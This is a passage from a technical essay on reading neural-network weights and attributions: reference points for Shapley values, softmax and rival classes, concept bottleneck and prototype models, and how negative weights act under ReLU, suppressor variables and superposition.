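where $\bar a_j$ is the average of feature $j$. When feature $i$ joins, $w_i \bar a_i$ gives way to $w_i a_i$ and nothing else changes. The gain is the same whichever features joined earlier, so averaging over the orders leaves it as it is:

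$$\phi_i = w_i\,(a_i - \bar a_i).$$

Lundberg and Lee give this formula as a corollary, but they mistakenly print the starting value as $b$. In the opening example with $b = 0$, the output is 2 and the contribution is −4, so the starting value must be 6, which is the model's average output, $b + \sum_j w_j \bar a_j$.

The small network shows how much the reference matters. If the whole dataset is (3, 1) and (1, 3), $h_1$ and $h_2$ both average 1.

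| | From zero, at (3, 1) | From zero, at (1, 3) | From the average, at (3, 1) | From the average, at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| $h_1 \to y$ (weight +2) | +4 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| $h_2 \to y$ (weight −3) | 0 | −6 | +3 | −3 |
| Output $y$ | 4 | −6 | 4 | −6 |

At (3, 1), $h_2$ is zero, but it makes the larger contribution relative to the average because it lowers $y$ by 3 on average and doesn't lower it on this input.

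Units in the same layer receive the same inputs, so they are rarely independent. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) handles this by replacing the plain average of each unknown feature with its average given the known ones. This can reverse the sign of a unit's contribution. Suppose two units always have equal activations, with average 3 and current value 1, and their weights are +2 and −1. The simple formula gives contributions of −4 and +2. But knowing one activation determines the other, so the first unit revealed gets the whole change of −2 and the second gets nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each unit a Shapley value of −1, even though the second unit has a negative weight and a below-average activation.

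Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the two versions conditional and interventional. The interventional version replaces some features with reference values without adjusting the others. For a linear model, it gives feature $i$ an attribution of $w_i(a_i - \bar a_i)$, even when the features are correlated. This version is better for reading weights because a unit with zero weight always gets zero attribution. Under the conditional version, such a unit can get credit for being correlated with one that affects the output.

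### What does zero stand for?

Explanation methods use different references. Lundberg and Lee note that layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction's score back through the network, in effect sets every unit's reference to zero. In DeepLIFT, a related method, the user chooses the reference. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they want authors to report the reference along with the result.

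The zero point of an input is often an arbitrary coding choice. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows this with a linear model that takes a person's height, weight and gender as inputs. Suppose a feature is 1 for women and 0 for men, with weight +2. Measured from zero, it contributes +2 for a woman and 0 for a man. If we instead code men as 1 and women as 0, change the weight to −2 and add 2 to the bias, the model's outputs stay the same, but the feature now contributes 0 for a woman and −2 for a man. If half the people are women, the contributions measured from the average are +1 for a woman and −1 for a man under both codings.

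Sometimes zero isn't a possible value of the input. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients by the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in the disease. A positive contribution should indicate health and a negative one disease. Suppose the weight toward "healthy" is +2 per cubic centimetre, the average volume is 3.5 and a patient has 2.5. Measured from zero, the contribution is +5, and every patient would get a positive number because volume is always positive. Measured from the average, it is −2, which indicates disease as intended.

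Hidden ReLU units are different, because the ReLU function fixes their zero and we can't move it by recoding. Strictly, zero means "below threshold". A unit with a bias of −1, for example, outputs zero whether its weighted inputs add up to 0.9 or to −50. Any further meaning depends on the case. A unit that detects red heads on birds may output zero because the head is plainly brown, because a branch hides the head, or because the head is reddish but not red enough.

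In the first case, the feature is absent, and zero is the right reference if we want to know what a red head would have added. When the head is hidden, the feature is unknown, and the average is a better placeholder because zero would treat missing evidence as evidence of a brown head. When the head is reddish, neither reference helps much, because only the pre-activation shows how close the unit came to its threshold.

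*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) raises the same difficulty for inputs: any baseline is also a legitimate value, so a real zero looks just like a missing value. The paper calls zero an arbitrary but reasonable choice, because a network's output for a zero input is often near zero. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) adds that what counts as "missing" varies by domain. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) points out that, with a zero baseline, a yes/no feature equal to 0 always gets a contribution of 0. If a loan application fails because the applicant has no income, the lack of income is therefore counted as contributing nothing to the result.

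How often the unit is active matters too. A unit that is off on 99% of inputs and outputs 5 on the rest has an average of 0.05. When it is on, its contribution is $5w$ measured from zero and $4.95w$ measured from the average. When it is off, the two values are 0 and $-0.05w$, so the choice hardly matters. But if a unit's activation never falls below 2 on real data, measuring from zero compares the network with a state it is never in. The average is the safer choice for such units. It is also the reference used in "mean ablation", which removes a unit by setting it to its average.

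### Rival classes

In most classifiers the last layer gives each class a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$P_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Adding the same vector $v$ to every class's weights changes every logit by the same amount, $v \cdot a$. This multiplies the softmax's numerator and every term of its denominator by $e^{v \cdot a}$, which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same on every input. For example, if one unit has weights of 1, 3 and 0 to three classes, we can subtract 4 from each and get −3, −1 and −4. Every weight is now negative, but the model's probabilities are unchanged.

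The sign of a single class weight therefore doesn't determine whether activation raises or lowers that class's probability. The difference between two class weights determines how activation changes the odds between those classes, because $\ln(P_k/P_l) = z_k - z_l$ changes by $w_k - w_l$ for each unit of activation. The shift cancels in this difference too. In the example, the sending unit favours the second class over the first and the first over the third.

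To find the effect on one class's probability, take the logarithm, $\ln P_k = z_k - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and differentiate with respect to the sender's activation. The first term gives $w_k$. The second gives $\sum_j w_j e^{z_j} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $\sum_j P_j w_j$. Since the derivative of $\ln P_k$ is the derivative of $P_k$ divided by $P_k$,

$$\frac{dP_k}{da} = P_k\Big(w_k - \sum_j P_j w_j\Big).$$

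A class's weight should be compared with the weights of its rivals. The class gains probability only if its weight is above the average for all the classes, with each class counted in proportion to its current probability.

With weights of 1, 3 and 0 and no other contributions, raising the activation from 0 to 1 has these effects:

| Class | Weight | Logit at $a=0$ | Probability at $a=0$ | Logit at $a=1$ | Probability at $a=1$ |
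|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.114 |
| Second | 3 | 0 | 0.333 | 3 | 0.844 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.042 |

The first class's logit rises, but its probability falls by about two thirds. The formula predicts this fall because, at $a = 0$, the first class's weight is 1, below the average weight of 4/3.

On another input, the same connection can have the opposite effect. If other units lower the second class's logit by 5, that class has almost no probability, the average weight at $a = 0$ is about 0.51, and raising the activation from 0 to 1 takes the first class from 0.498 to 0.705. The connection therefore supports the first class's logit on every input, but its effect on that class's probability is indeterminate. Raising the activation always increases the probability of the class with the largest weight and decreases that of the class with the smallest.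 For classes in between, the direction depends on the input. With only two classes, there are none in between, so the difference between the two weights determines which class gains.

Subtracting the plain average of the weights turns 1, 3 and 0 into −0.33, 1.67 and −1.33. The resulting signs are correct when the model gives all classes equal probability, but unreliable when it gives some classes a higher probability than others.

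### Concepts by name

Concept bottleneck models are a good place to apply both points, because people are meant to read their last layer. That layer is linear and computes the class scores from the layer before it, which has one unit for each named concept, such as "a red head".

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built such models without hand-labelled concepts. They asked the language model GPT-3 which features matter for each class. They then trained a layer to follow the scores that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gives each concept on each image. They dropped concepts that the layer tracked poorly and trained a sparse last layer with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their model was 71.95% accurate, compared with 76.13% for the ordinary network and 74.35%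 for an ordinary network with a sparse last layer.

Before computing contributions, they standardise each concept score, so that 0 is the average. Weight times score is then exactly the Shapley value from the average, and roughly speaking, half the story is told by concepts that score below it. The explanations word those as "NOT concept":

| Weight | Concept score | Wording for one image | Contribution to the class |
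|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above average | concept | Positive |
| Positive | Below average | NOT concept | Negative |
| Negative | Above average | concept | Negative |
| Negative | Below average | NOT concept | Positive |

In their example of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributes most to the prediction, and the lack of "a rosy breast" also raises the model's confidence, as in the last row of the table. However, their diagrams of the last layer use "NOT concept" to mark a negative weight. So "NOT a rosy breast" can mean either that this image scored low on rosy breasts or that rosy breasts count against the class on any image.

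"Below average" is also a weaker claim than "not". Suppose a concept is present in 10% of images, with a raw score of 1 when present and 0 when absent. After standardising, presence scores +3 and absence −0.33. If the concept is present in 90% of images instead, presence scores +0.33 and absence −3. So a "NOT" with a large score usually means that the image lacks something common. When the concept is rare, "NOT" means little more than that the image is like most others in lacking it.

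The same applies to corrections by hand. When the model misclassified a strainer as a poke bonnet, Oikarinen and colleagues changed the score of "a hat" from 2.70 to 0, and the prediction became "strainer". On this scale, 0 is the score of an average image. That is close to "no hat" if few images contain one, but setting the score to 0 for a concept that appears in most images would leave it mostly in place.

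The choice of rival class also matters. The concept "citrus fruit" has strong positive weights to both "Orange" and "Lemon". It favors both over "bicycle", but its effect on the choice between them depends only on the difference between the two weights. Oikarinen and colleagues correct mistakes by adding an amount to a concept's weight for the right class and subtracting the same amount from its weight for the wrong one, which changes the difference by twice that amount. Five such edits corrected the predictions for 38 validation images and made 17 correct predictions wrong.

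Later models of this kind differ in how they set the reference. *VLG-CBM* (2024) still normalises concept scores with the training average and variance. *Show and Tell* (2025), which also maps where each concept appears in the image, feeds its pooled scores directly into a sparse layer whose weights can have either sign. If those scores can be negative, its contributions are ambiguous in the same way as a tanh unit's.

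*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) returns to zero as the reference. Its text classifiers pass every concept score through ReLU before the last layer because a negative score is ambiguous: it could mean that the concept is absent or that the text expresses its opposite. In a film review, a negative score for "good acting" might come from a review that ignores the acting or from one that complains about it. The weights can still be positive or negative, but the scores are now nonnegative, so the sign rule applies in full.

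The drawback is that the two cases now look the same, since both give zero. A model can distinguish a complaint from silence only if it has a separate concept, such as "bad acting". Sun and colleagues make zero more ambiguous in their training data. They generate concepts class by class and set a concept's target score to zero on every text from another class. If "good acting" came from the positive class, a negative review that praises the acting would get a target of zero for that concept. A zero target can therefore mean either that the concept is absent or that the text belongs to another class.

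This correction of the targets makes a large difference to accuracy:

| Dataset | Concept model, uncorrected targets | Concept model, corrected targets | Ordinary RoBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AGnews (news topics) | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

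A model with nonnegative concept scores can be highly accurate, at least on these tasks. The comparison doesn't measure how much the ReLU itself reduces accuracy, because both versions of the concept model use it.

Making scores nonnegative isn't enough to make zero meaningful. *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes "fuzzy" models that use the logistic function, whose output never reaches zero, so every concept contributes a little to every class it has a weight to. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compared its own nonnegative concept space with using the logistic function, squaring, and not making the scores nonnegative at all. It scaled each set of scores to length 1 and added up their absolute values, so a lower total means fewer active concepts. Its own concept space gave totals at least four times smaller than the alternatives for images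 and two times smaller for text.

Representing absence separately solves the problem of "NOT" more thoroughly. Concept embedding models, which *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* also describes, compute two vectors for each concept, one for its presence and one for its absence. Absence can then affect the output through its own vector, and its influence no longer depends on where the zero is. But because each concept is now a vector with many weights, its influence can't be read from a single sign.

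### Prototypes and the scoring sheet

Prototype networks replace named concepts with examples. ProtoPNet, from 2019, learns ten small image patches for each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It measures how closely any part of a new image resembles each patch, and a linear layer turns these similarities, which are always positive, into class scores.

In the first stage of training, each prototype has a fixed weight of +1 to its own class and −0.5 to every other class. The negative weights are meant to make resembling a sparrow count against being a warbler, but softmax makes them redundant. Adding 0.5 to all of a prototype's weights changes them to +1.5 for its own class and 0 for the rest, and leaves every probability unchanged. With these new weights, the sparrow prototype still lowers the warbler's probability, because it raises the sparrow's score.

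The last stage of ProtoPNet's training penalises the weights to other classes, pushing them toward zero. This is meant to avoid reasoning by elimination, such as classifying a bird as a warbler because it isn't a sparrow. By the same argument, the penalty could remove every −0.5 weight without changing any predictions. This makes the weights easier to read, but the elimination still happens in the softmax and no longer shows in the weights.

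*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) gives each prototype a presence score between 0 and 1 and computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these presence scores. It allows no negative weights, so a prototype can raise a class's score but never lower it.

In PIP-Net, a score of zero has to mean that a prototype is absent, so Nauta and colleagues reject batch normalisation, which would subtract an average and give absent prototypes a nonzero score. Label-free CBM subtracts the average on purpose. Keeping zero as "absent" allows PIP-Net to abstain, because all the class scores stay near zero when it finds no relevant prototype. A softmax would still produce probabilities that add up to 1. With thresholds set to accept 95% of cat and dog pictures, the model trained on pets accepted 0.9% of car pictures but 12.9% of bird pictures.

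PIP-Net does use softmax while it trains, but first it replaces each class score $o_k$ with $\ln(o_k^2 + 1)$. The exponential in the softmax undoes the logarithm, which leaves

$$P_k = \frac{o_k^2 + 1}{\sum_j (o_j^2 + 1)}.$$

With this step, adding the same amount to every class's weights changes the probabilities, so zero is a fixed reference point, which it isn't under ordinary softmax. The classes still compete, though. If a prototype's weights for three classes are 1, 3 and 0, raising its presence from 0 to 1 lowers the first class's probability from 0.333 to 2/13, or about 0.154. At test time the scores are plain sums, so the same change adds one point to the first class and three to the second, and the first class falls two points further behind the second even though its own score rises.

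Negative evidence also enters one layer earlier. At each image location, PIP-Net's prototype scores sum to 1, so raising one prototype's score lowers the combined score of the others. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026), which works out which prototype scores are enough to guarantee a prediction, describes this as one prototype consuming part of the patch's probability. Suppose a prototype with weight 2 to "sparrow" drops from 0.9 to 0.3 because the patch now resembles a different prototype. If no other patch scores above 0.3 for the original prototype, the sparrow score falls by 1.2. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a study of chest X-ray classifiers, states that PIP-Net's prototypes can only add evidence, which is true of the last layer but not of the whole network.

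A scoring sheet can't easily represent a class defined by the absence of something. Nauta and colleagues use a toy dataset in which one class has pictures with a sun or a dog and the other has pictures with neither. When the sun and dog prototypes are both at zero, they add nothing to either class's score. The second class can score higher only if some other prototype, perhaps one for the background, adds to its score. Negative weights on the sun and dog prototypes wouldn't help, because they too would be multiplied by zero. Otherwise, the network would need a bias or a reference other than zero.

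Several successors have kept the nonnegative weights. *PiPViT* (2025) uses them to classify retinal images, and it recommends a power higher than 2 in the logarithm so that strong matches count for more and weak ones for less. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) builds on PIP-Net because users often find its prototypes unclear, so a connection with a reliable sign may still come from a unit that nobody can name. The sparse weights are convenient for *Beyond $L_2$* because the prototypes with a nonzero weight to the predicted class give that class's exact score. These prototypes explain only part of the prediction, though, because the class must also outscore its rivals.

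Other researchers have brought back negative evidence. *Argumentative Interpretable Image Classification* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2024) presented ProtoSpArX, and *ProtoArgNet* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2025) developed it further. Both methods combine prototypes through layers with positive and negative weights, which SpArX turns into supports and attacks. In ProtoArgNet, each class gets a map of the image whose values add up to its score. When Ayoobi and colleagues coloured the tail black in an image of a Baird's sparrow, the map for that species was positive at the head, which still looked like a Baird's sparrow's, and negative at the tail, which didn't.

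| Model | Weights to classes | Birds (CUB) | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Either sign | 79.2% | 86.1% |
| PIP-Net, ResNet50 backbone | Nonnegative | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt backbone | Nonnegative | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| ProtoSpArX | Either sign | 83.4% | 89.3% |
| ProtoArgNet | Either sign | 85.4% | 89.3% |

PIP-Net beat ProtoPNet without any negative weights, so negative weights can't be essential for accuracy on these datasets. The table is poor evidence about how much they help, because the models also differ in their training and their backbones (the networks that process the image first). ProtoArgNet's paper compares it with the ResNet50 version of PIP-Net, and against the ConvNeXt version its lead shrinks to 1.1 points on both datasets. The task in a third test was to spot a triangle in the first column of a grid and a circle in the third column of the same row. ProtoArgNet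 scored 99.8%, while ProtoPNet and PIP-Net scored about 50%, which is chance. The gap arises because ProtoArgNet uses the shapes' positions, which the older models' scores leave out.

Ayoobi and colleagues made a more direct comparison in the ProtoSpArX paper by swapping one part at a time. Replacing the final network of supports and attacks with a simple linear classifier lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 82.7% on birds and from 89.3% to 88.9% on cars. The linear classifier can also have negative weights, so even this small difference may come from the network's extra layers.

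ProtoArgNet's maps also depend on the choice of rival classes. If its class scores go through a softmax, adding the same map to every class would not change the probabilities, but it could change the value at the sparrow's tail from negative to positive. With two classes, as Ayoobi and colleagues note for ProtoSpArX, a region that supports one class attacks the other. Subtracting the runner-up's map from the winner's is more informative when there are 200 species, because it shows which parts of the image favoured one bird over the other.

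## What negative weights do when activations stop at zero

Let a ReLU unit have one excitatory sender with activation $e$ and one inhibitory sender with activation $i$, neither of them ever negative:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(2e - 3i).$$

Under the sign rule, the first connection supports the unit's pre-activation and the second opposes it on every input. But their effects on the activation are asymmetric.

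| $e$ | $i$ | Pre-activation | Activation | Activation with the inhibitor removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

At $e = i = 1$, the inhibitor turns the unit off. Raising $i$ to 2 lowers the pre-activation to −4, but the activation stays at zero. At $e = 0$, removing the inhibitor has no effect, because there is no excitation for it to cancel. In general, the inhibitor lowers the activation by the smaller of $2e$ and $3i$, so never by more than the excitation, $2e$. But for any fixed $i$, a large enough $e$ makes the activation as high as we like.

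Removal experiments can therefore miss inhibitors. Even an inhibitor with a large weight has no removal effect on inputs that don't excite the receiving unit. Two inhibitors can also hide each other's effects. If $e = 1$ and each contributes −3, removing either one leaves the unit off.

*Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks* notes that under ReLU, negative weights "only dampen activity". Networks still need them to compute some functions. If all the weights in a ReLU network are nonnegative, raising an input can never lower an output, so the network can't compute "exclusive or", where turning on the second input when the first is already on must switch the output off.

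### Images that excite and inhibit at once

Researchers usually find out what a unit detects by collecting the images that excite it most. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, argue against studying inhibition the same way, through the images with the lowest pre-activations, because ReLU discards the difference between a very negative pre-activation and a slightly negative one. ReLU outputs zero for both −4 and −1, so training is unlikely to have produced negative weights in order to reach −4.

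They also doubted that people could make sense of such images, and tested this with 48 participants, using 15 features from each of three layers of the vision model InceptionV1. Each trial showed six images that strongly excited one feature. From nine other images, participants picked the one that would excite the feature most and then the one that would excite it least. Participants were good at finding the exciting image in every layer, but they found the inhibiting one significantly more often in the first layer than in the middle or late layer. A first-layer feature that detects orange above black has a clear opposite, black above orange, but a feature that detects part of an animal seems to have none.

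Hamblin and colleagues propose looking instead at maximally tense images, which both excite and inhibit a feature. Without the negative weights, the feature would wrongly activate on these images.

To find such images, they take each unit in an earlier layer and multiply its activation by the gradient of the feature with respect to that activation. For a directly connected unit, this product is the contribution. They add up the positive products to get $E^+$ and the absolute values of the negative ones to get $E^-$. In the example above, $e = i = 1$ gives $E^+ = 2$ and $E^- = 3$, while $e = i = 0$ gives zero for both. The feature's activation is zero in both cases, but only the first image is tense.

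The method assumes that $E^+ - E^-$ roughly equals the feature's pre-activation. For class scores, this difference correlated almost perfectly with the true value when measured from most hidden layers, but poorly when measured from the pixels. Batch normalisation also weakened the correlation.

For a unit that detects curves, some tense images contained an exciting curve in one place and an inhibiting curve in another, and a heatmap was enough to explain them. In other images, excitation and inhibition came from the same spot, so Hamblin and colleagues generated two pictures, one exaggerating whatever excited the unit and the other whatever inhibited it. They checked this method by feeding such pictures back into the model for 20 random units in each of five layers, and the pictures pushed the units in the expected directions.

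They also draw an "attribution atlas" for a whole feature. They keep the 10,000 photographs with the largest attributions out of 100,000, arrange them on a map so that images with similar attributions lie close together, and generate one picture for each region. The atlas for one InceptionV1 unit suggests that its negative weights merely keep the response moderate when coarse, blurry patterns appear together with something that excites the unit. The unit had looked as if it detected the absence of such patterns.

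The human experiment is good evidence against relying on maximally inhibiting images, but it didn't test whether people understand tense images any better. A related conference abstract by Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, describes inhibition as a "surround" that keeps a feature's response selective. It reports that experiments disabling inhibitory connections support this account, but gives no figures.

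### Objects and backgrounds

If negative weights mostly reduce responses, they may carry different kinds of features from positive weights. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce (*Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models*, ICLR 2026) found such a difference in networks trained on ImageNet. Removing a class unit's positive inputs disrupted the object in the unit's preferred image, while removing its negative inputs mainly altered the background texture.

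The experiment's design and figures come from a machine-written summary, Papernotes' *Feature Segregation by Signed Weights in Artificial Vision Systems and Biological Models*, so they deserve some caution. The researchers sorted a unit's positive weights by size and deleted the largest until they had removed a chosen share of the total. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a share of 0.7, for example, they would delete the 4 and the 3. They did the same separately for negative weights. After each deletion, they used an image generator and an evolutionary algorithm to look for the image that excited the unit most. They made 20 images per unit and condition for 100 classes.

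Deleting positive weights sharply reduced the score that an object detector gave these images, but deleting negative weights barely changed it. The two signs were about equally common, so a shortage of negative weights doesn't explain the difference. The difference was larger in networks trained to resist adversarial images. The rank correlation between a network's robustness and the change in image similarity was −0.51 with 70% of the positive weights removed, and −0.52 for negative weights. The difference disappeared in networks with tanh units.

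Part of this result follows from the search for maximally exciting images. The image that maximises $2e - 3i$ has a high $e$ and an $i$ of zero. If we delete the weight of −3, that image is still among the best, though the search may now produce images with some $i$. If we delete the weight of +2, all images with an $i$ of zero are equally good, whether or not they contain the object. With tanh senders, a negative weight can also raise the target when the sender is negative, so the two deletions should do similar damage, and they did.

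This argument doesn't explain why negative weights are associated with backgrounds in particular. The intermediate layers provide better evidence for that association. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce looked at channels in these layers whose outgoing weights nearly all had one sign, as Dale's principle would require. Channels with mostly positive weights responded to compact, object-like features, while those with mostly negative weights responded to dispersed, background-like features. In the output layer, though, a weight's sign also depends on the constant that softmax ignores, so "negative" means little more than "lower than for other classes" there.

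The researchers then recorded from areas V1, V4 and IT of the macaque visual cortex and predicted the neurons' responses with linear models built on the activations that feed a network's class units. According to Papernotes, they fitted 59 models on 160 images. Removing positive inputs from these models again changed the preferred images more than removing negative ones. When the researchers cleared the background around a real neuron's preferred feature, the neuron's response rose, as expected if the background had been inhibiting it. However, a negative weight in a fitted model isn't an inhibitory synapse, and the background could have lowered the response in another way.

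Negative weights help such models predict. In *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells*, the median correlation between the model's predictions and the responses on test data fell from 0.60 to 0.52 when the model could use only excitatory parts.

### Evidence against the target

"Background" and "surround" describe what the inhibiting features look like, but not what a negative weight does for the computation. There are at least four possibilities.

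The simplest interpretation of a negative weight is that the sending unit detects evidence against what the target unit represents. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues illustrate this in *What is Missing?* (2026) with a model of motion detection in the fruit fly. One unit detects rightward motion, another detects leftward motion, and the output subtracts the second from the first. The output is high only if something moves right and nothing moves left.

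Ordinary explanations of a high output highlight only the rightward motion, because when nothing moves left, the leftward detector is at zero and contributes nothing. Hesse and colleagues therefore compute the attribution for a class on images of other classes, where the inhibiting pattern is present and gets a negative score. They also search for the image patches that lower a unit's pre-activation most.

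To test whether such patches really inhibit, they took the 100 images that most excited each unit in a model's last layer before the classifier. They pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each image and averaged the activations:

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
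| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, average activation was about 65% lower with the least activating patches than with random patches. The test suits ReLU because it starts from images that excite the unit, and inhibition can show up in the activation only on such images. It measures inhibition through the whole network, so it can't show which weight is responsible.

An older method labels a unit "NOT water" if the unit tends to be active where there is no water. Patches chosen by that method lowered activations no more than random patches did (2.51 against 2.53 in VGG19). A unit may be inactive near water only because nothing there excites it.

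In ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues found that units responding to one class were often inhibited by closely related classes. For example, a unit that helped to recognise Border Collies responded less to patches showing Leonbergers, another dog breed. They inspected examples and did not count how common this is, but it makes sense. Two dog detectors are excited by mostly the same features, so inhibition is more useful for telling two breeds apart than for telling a dog from a car.

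### Negation

The fly's detector needs rightward motion to be active at all. If the excitation comes from the bias instead, a unit can respond to absence alone. With two inputs that are each 0 or 1, take

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2).$$

This unit outputs 1 when both inputs are absent and 0 in the other three cases. A positive weight from it to a class makes the absence of both inputs count as evidence for that class. PIP-Net's scoring sheet had no such unit for its toy class of pictures with neither a sun nor a dog.

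Weight signs have to be read together with the bias. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) use positive weights and a negative bias to compute "and" with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is 1 only if both inputs are present. In small networks trained on logical formulas, they found softened versions of such units, with real numbers in place of the exact 1s, and they recovered complete computations from the pattern of positive, negative and zero weights.

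Negative weights can also help a network detect that a feature is present. In *Denoising Autoencoder with Modulated Lateral Connections Learns Invariant Representations of Natural Images*, Rasmus, Raiko and Valpola (2014) trained ReLU networks to remove noise they had added to small image patches. Second-layer units that responded similarly when the image shifted had far more negative than positive incoming weights, and the most invariant units tended to have only negative ones.

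Rasmus and colleagues explain this with a unit that has three inputs, each with weight −1, and a bias of 1. It outputs 1 if all inputs are absent and 0 otherwise. A later layer that reads this unit with a negative weight gets "at least one input is present":

| Inputs present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3)$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2-x_3)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

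With positive weights alone, a ReLU unit would count its active inputs. Its output levels off only at zero, so to get a response that levels off at the top, the network has to invert the unit, using negative incoming weights. Someone who saw only those incoming weights might think every input suppresses the unit, when it in fact pools several versions of the same feature.

A network can also learn to use a feature's absence as a shortcut. In a collection of skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions. Hesse and colleagues strengthened this correlation by adding a patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. They trained one model normally, a second with a penalty for using the patch as evidence for "benign", and a third with both that penalty and another for using the patch as evidence against "malignant".

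| Training | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch | Average accuracy, no patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99% | 0% | 51% |
| Penalty for "benign" | 88% | 17% | 77% |
| Penalty for both | 88% | 43% | 81% |

The difference between the two class scores explains the second row. If the patch has weight +1 to "benign" and −1 to "malignant", it shifts that difference by 2, and deleting the positive weight still leaves a shift of 1. Adding a patch to malignant images still cut the third model's accuracy on them from 88% to 43%, which suggests that much of the shortcut remained. Hesse and colleagues consider the bias largely removed because the model's average accuracy matched that of a model trained without the bias.

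### Cancelling shared noise

A sender can have a large negative weight even though it is unrelated to the class. Suppose a sensor measures a signal plus some noise, and a second sensor picks up only the noise:

$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}.$$

With weights of +1 and −1, the noise cancels and the output equals the signal.

| Signal | Noise | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
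|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first sensor gives the same reading in the first two cases, so only the second sensor can distinguish them. Yet if noise and signal are independent, the second sensor's reading alone provides no information about the signal. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Its contribution here is never positive, so it opposes the output by definition, but a high $x_2$ is not a sign that the signal is absent.

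Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, credit this example to a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues and extend it to noise that the two inputs share only in part. If the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best classifier has weights in the ratio

$$w_1 : w_2 = 1 : -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

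The second weight doesn't depend on the class. Its sign is the opposite of the sign of the correlation between the noise in the two inputs. Its size can also mislead. With $c = 0.9$ and $s_1$ three times $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is −2.7, so the suppressor looks almost three times as important as the input that carries the signal.

Wilming and colleagues worked out that gradients, LIME, integrated gradients, the usual form of SHAP, and tests that delete or shuffle an input all assign some importance to the suppressor in this classifier. Several methods that use the statistics of the data assign it none. One of these, the "pattern" proposed by Haufe and colleagues, replaces each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output. In the example above, the output is the signal, so the covariance is positive for $x_1$ and zero for $x_2$.

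An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), also found that many popular methods perform poorly when suppressors are present. The pattern applies to linear models, and Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen extend it to non-linear models in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025). They fit a linear model around a single input and convert its weights into a pattern, which reduced false attributions on a benchmark of non-linear tasks.

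Whether it is an error to give the suppressor nonzero importance depends on what "importance" means. Wilming and colleagues call an input important only if it is statistically associated with the target. The suppressor fails that test, but the network uses it and predicts worse without it. The negative weight correctly shows that raising $x_2$ lowers the network's output, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that $x_2$ is associated with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that an explanation may lead people to change a suppressor in order to change the outcome, when doing so would change only the prediction.

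### Suppressing interference

Superposition can create the same problem within a network. Suppose one hidden unit stores two unrelated features, $A = f + g$, and another stores only the second, $B = g$. A later unit can recover $f$ by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(A - B)$. The weight of −1 on $B$ subtracts $g$, with the same arithmetic that removes shared noise, and doesn't reflect any relation between $f$ and $g$ in the data.

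Interference can also be negative in the first place, and ReLU makes that much cheaper. Let a unit read $f$ with weight 1 and pick up some $g$ by accident, with each feature either 0 or 1:

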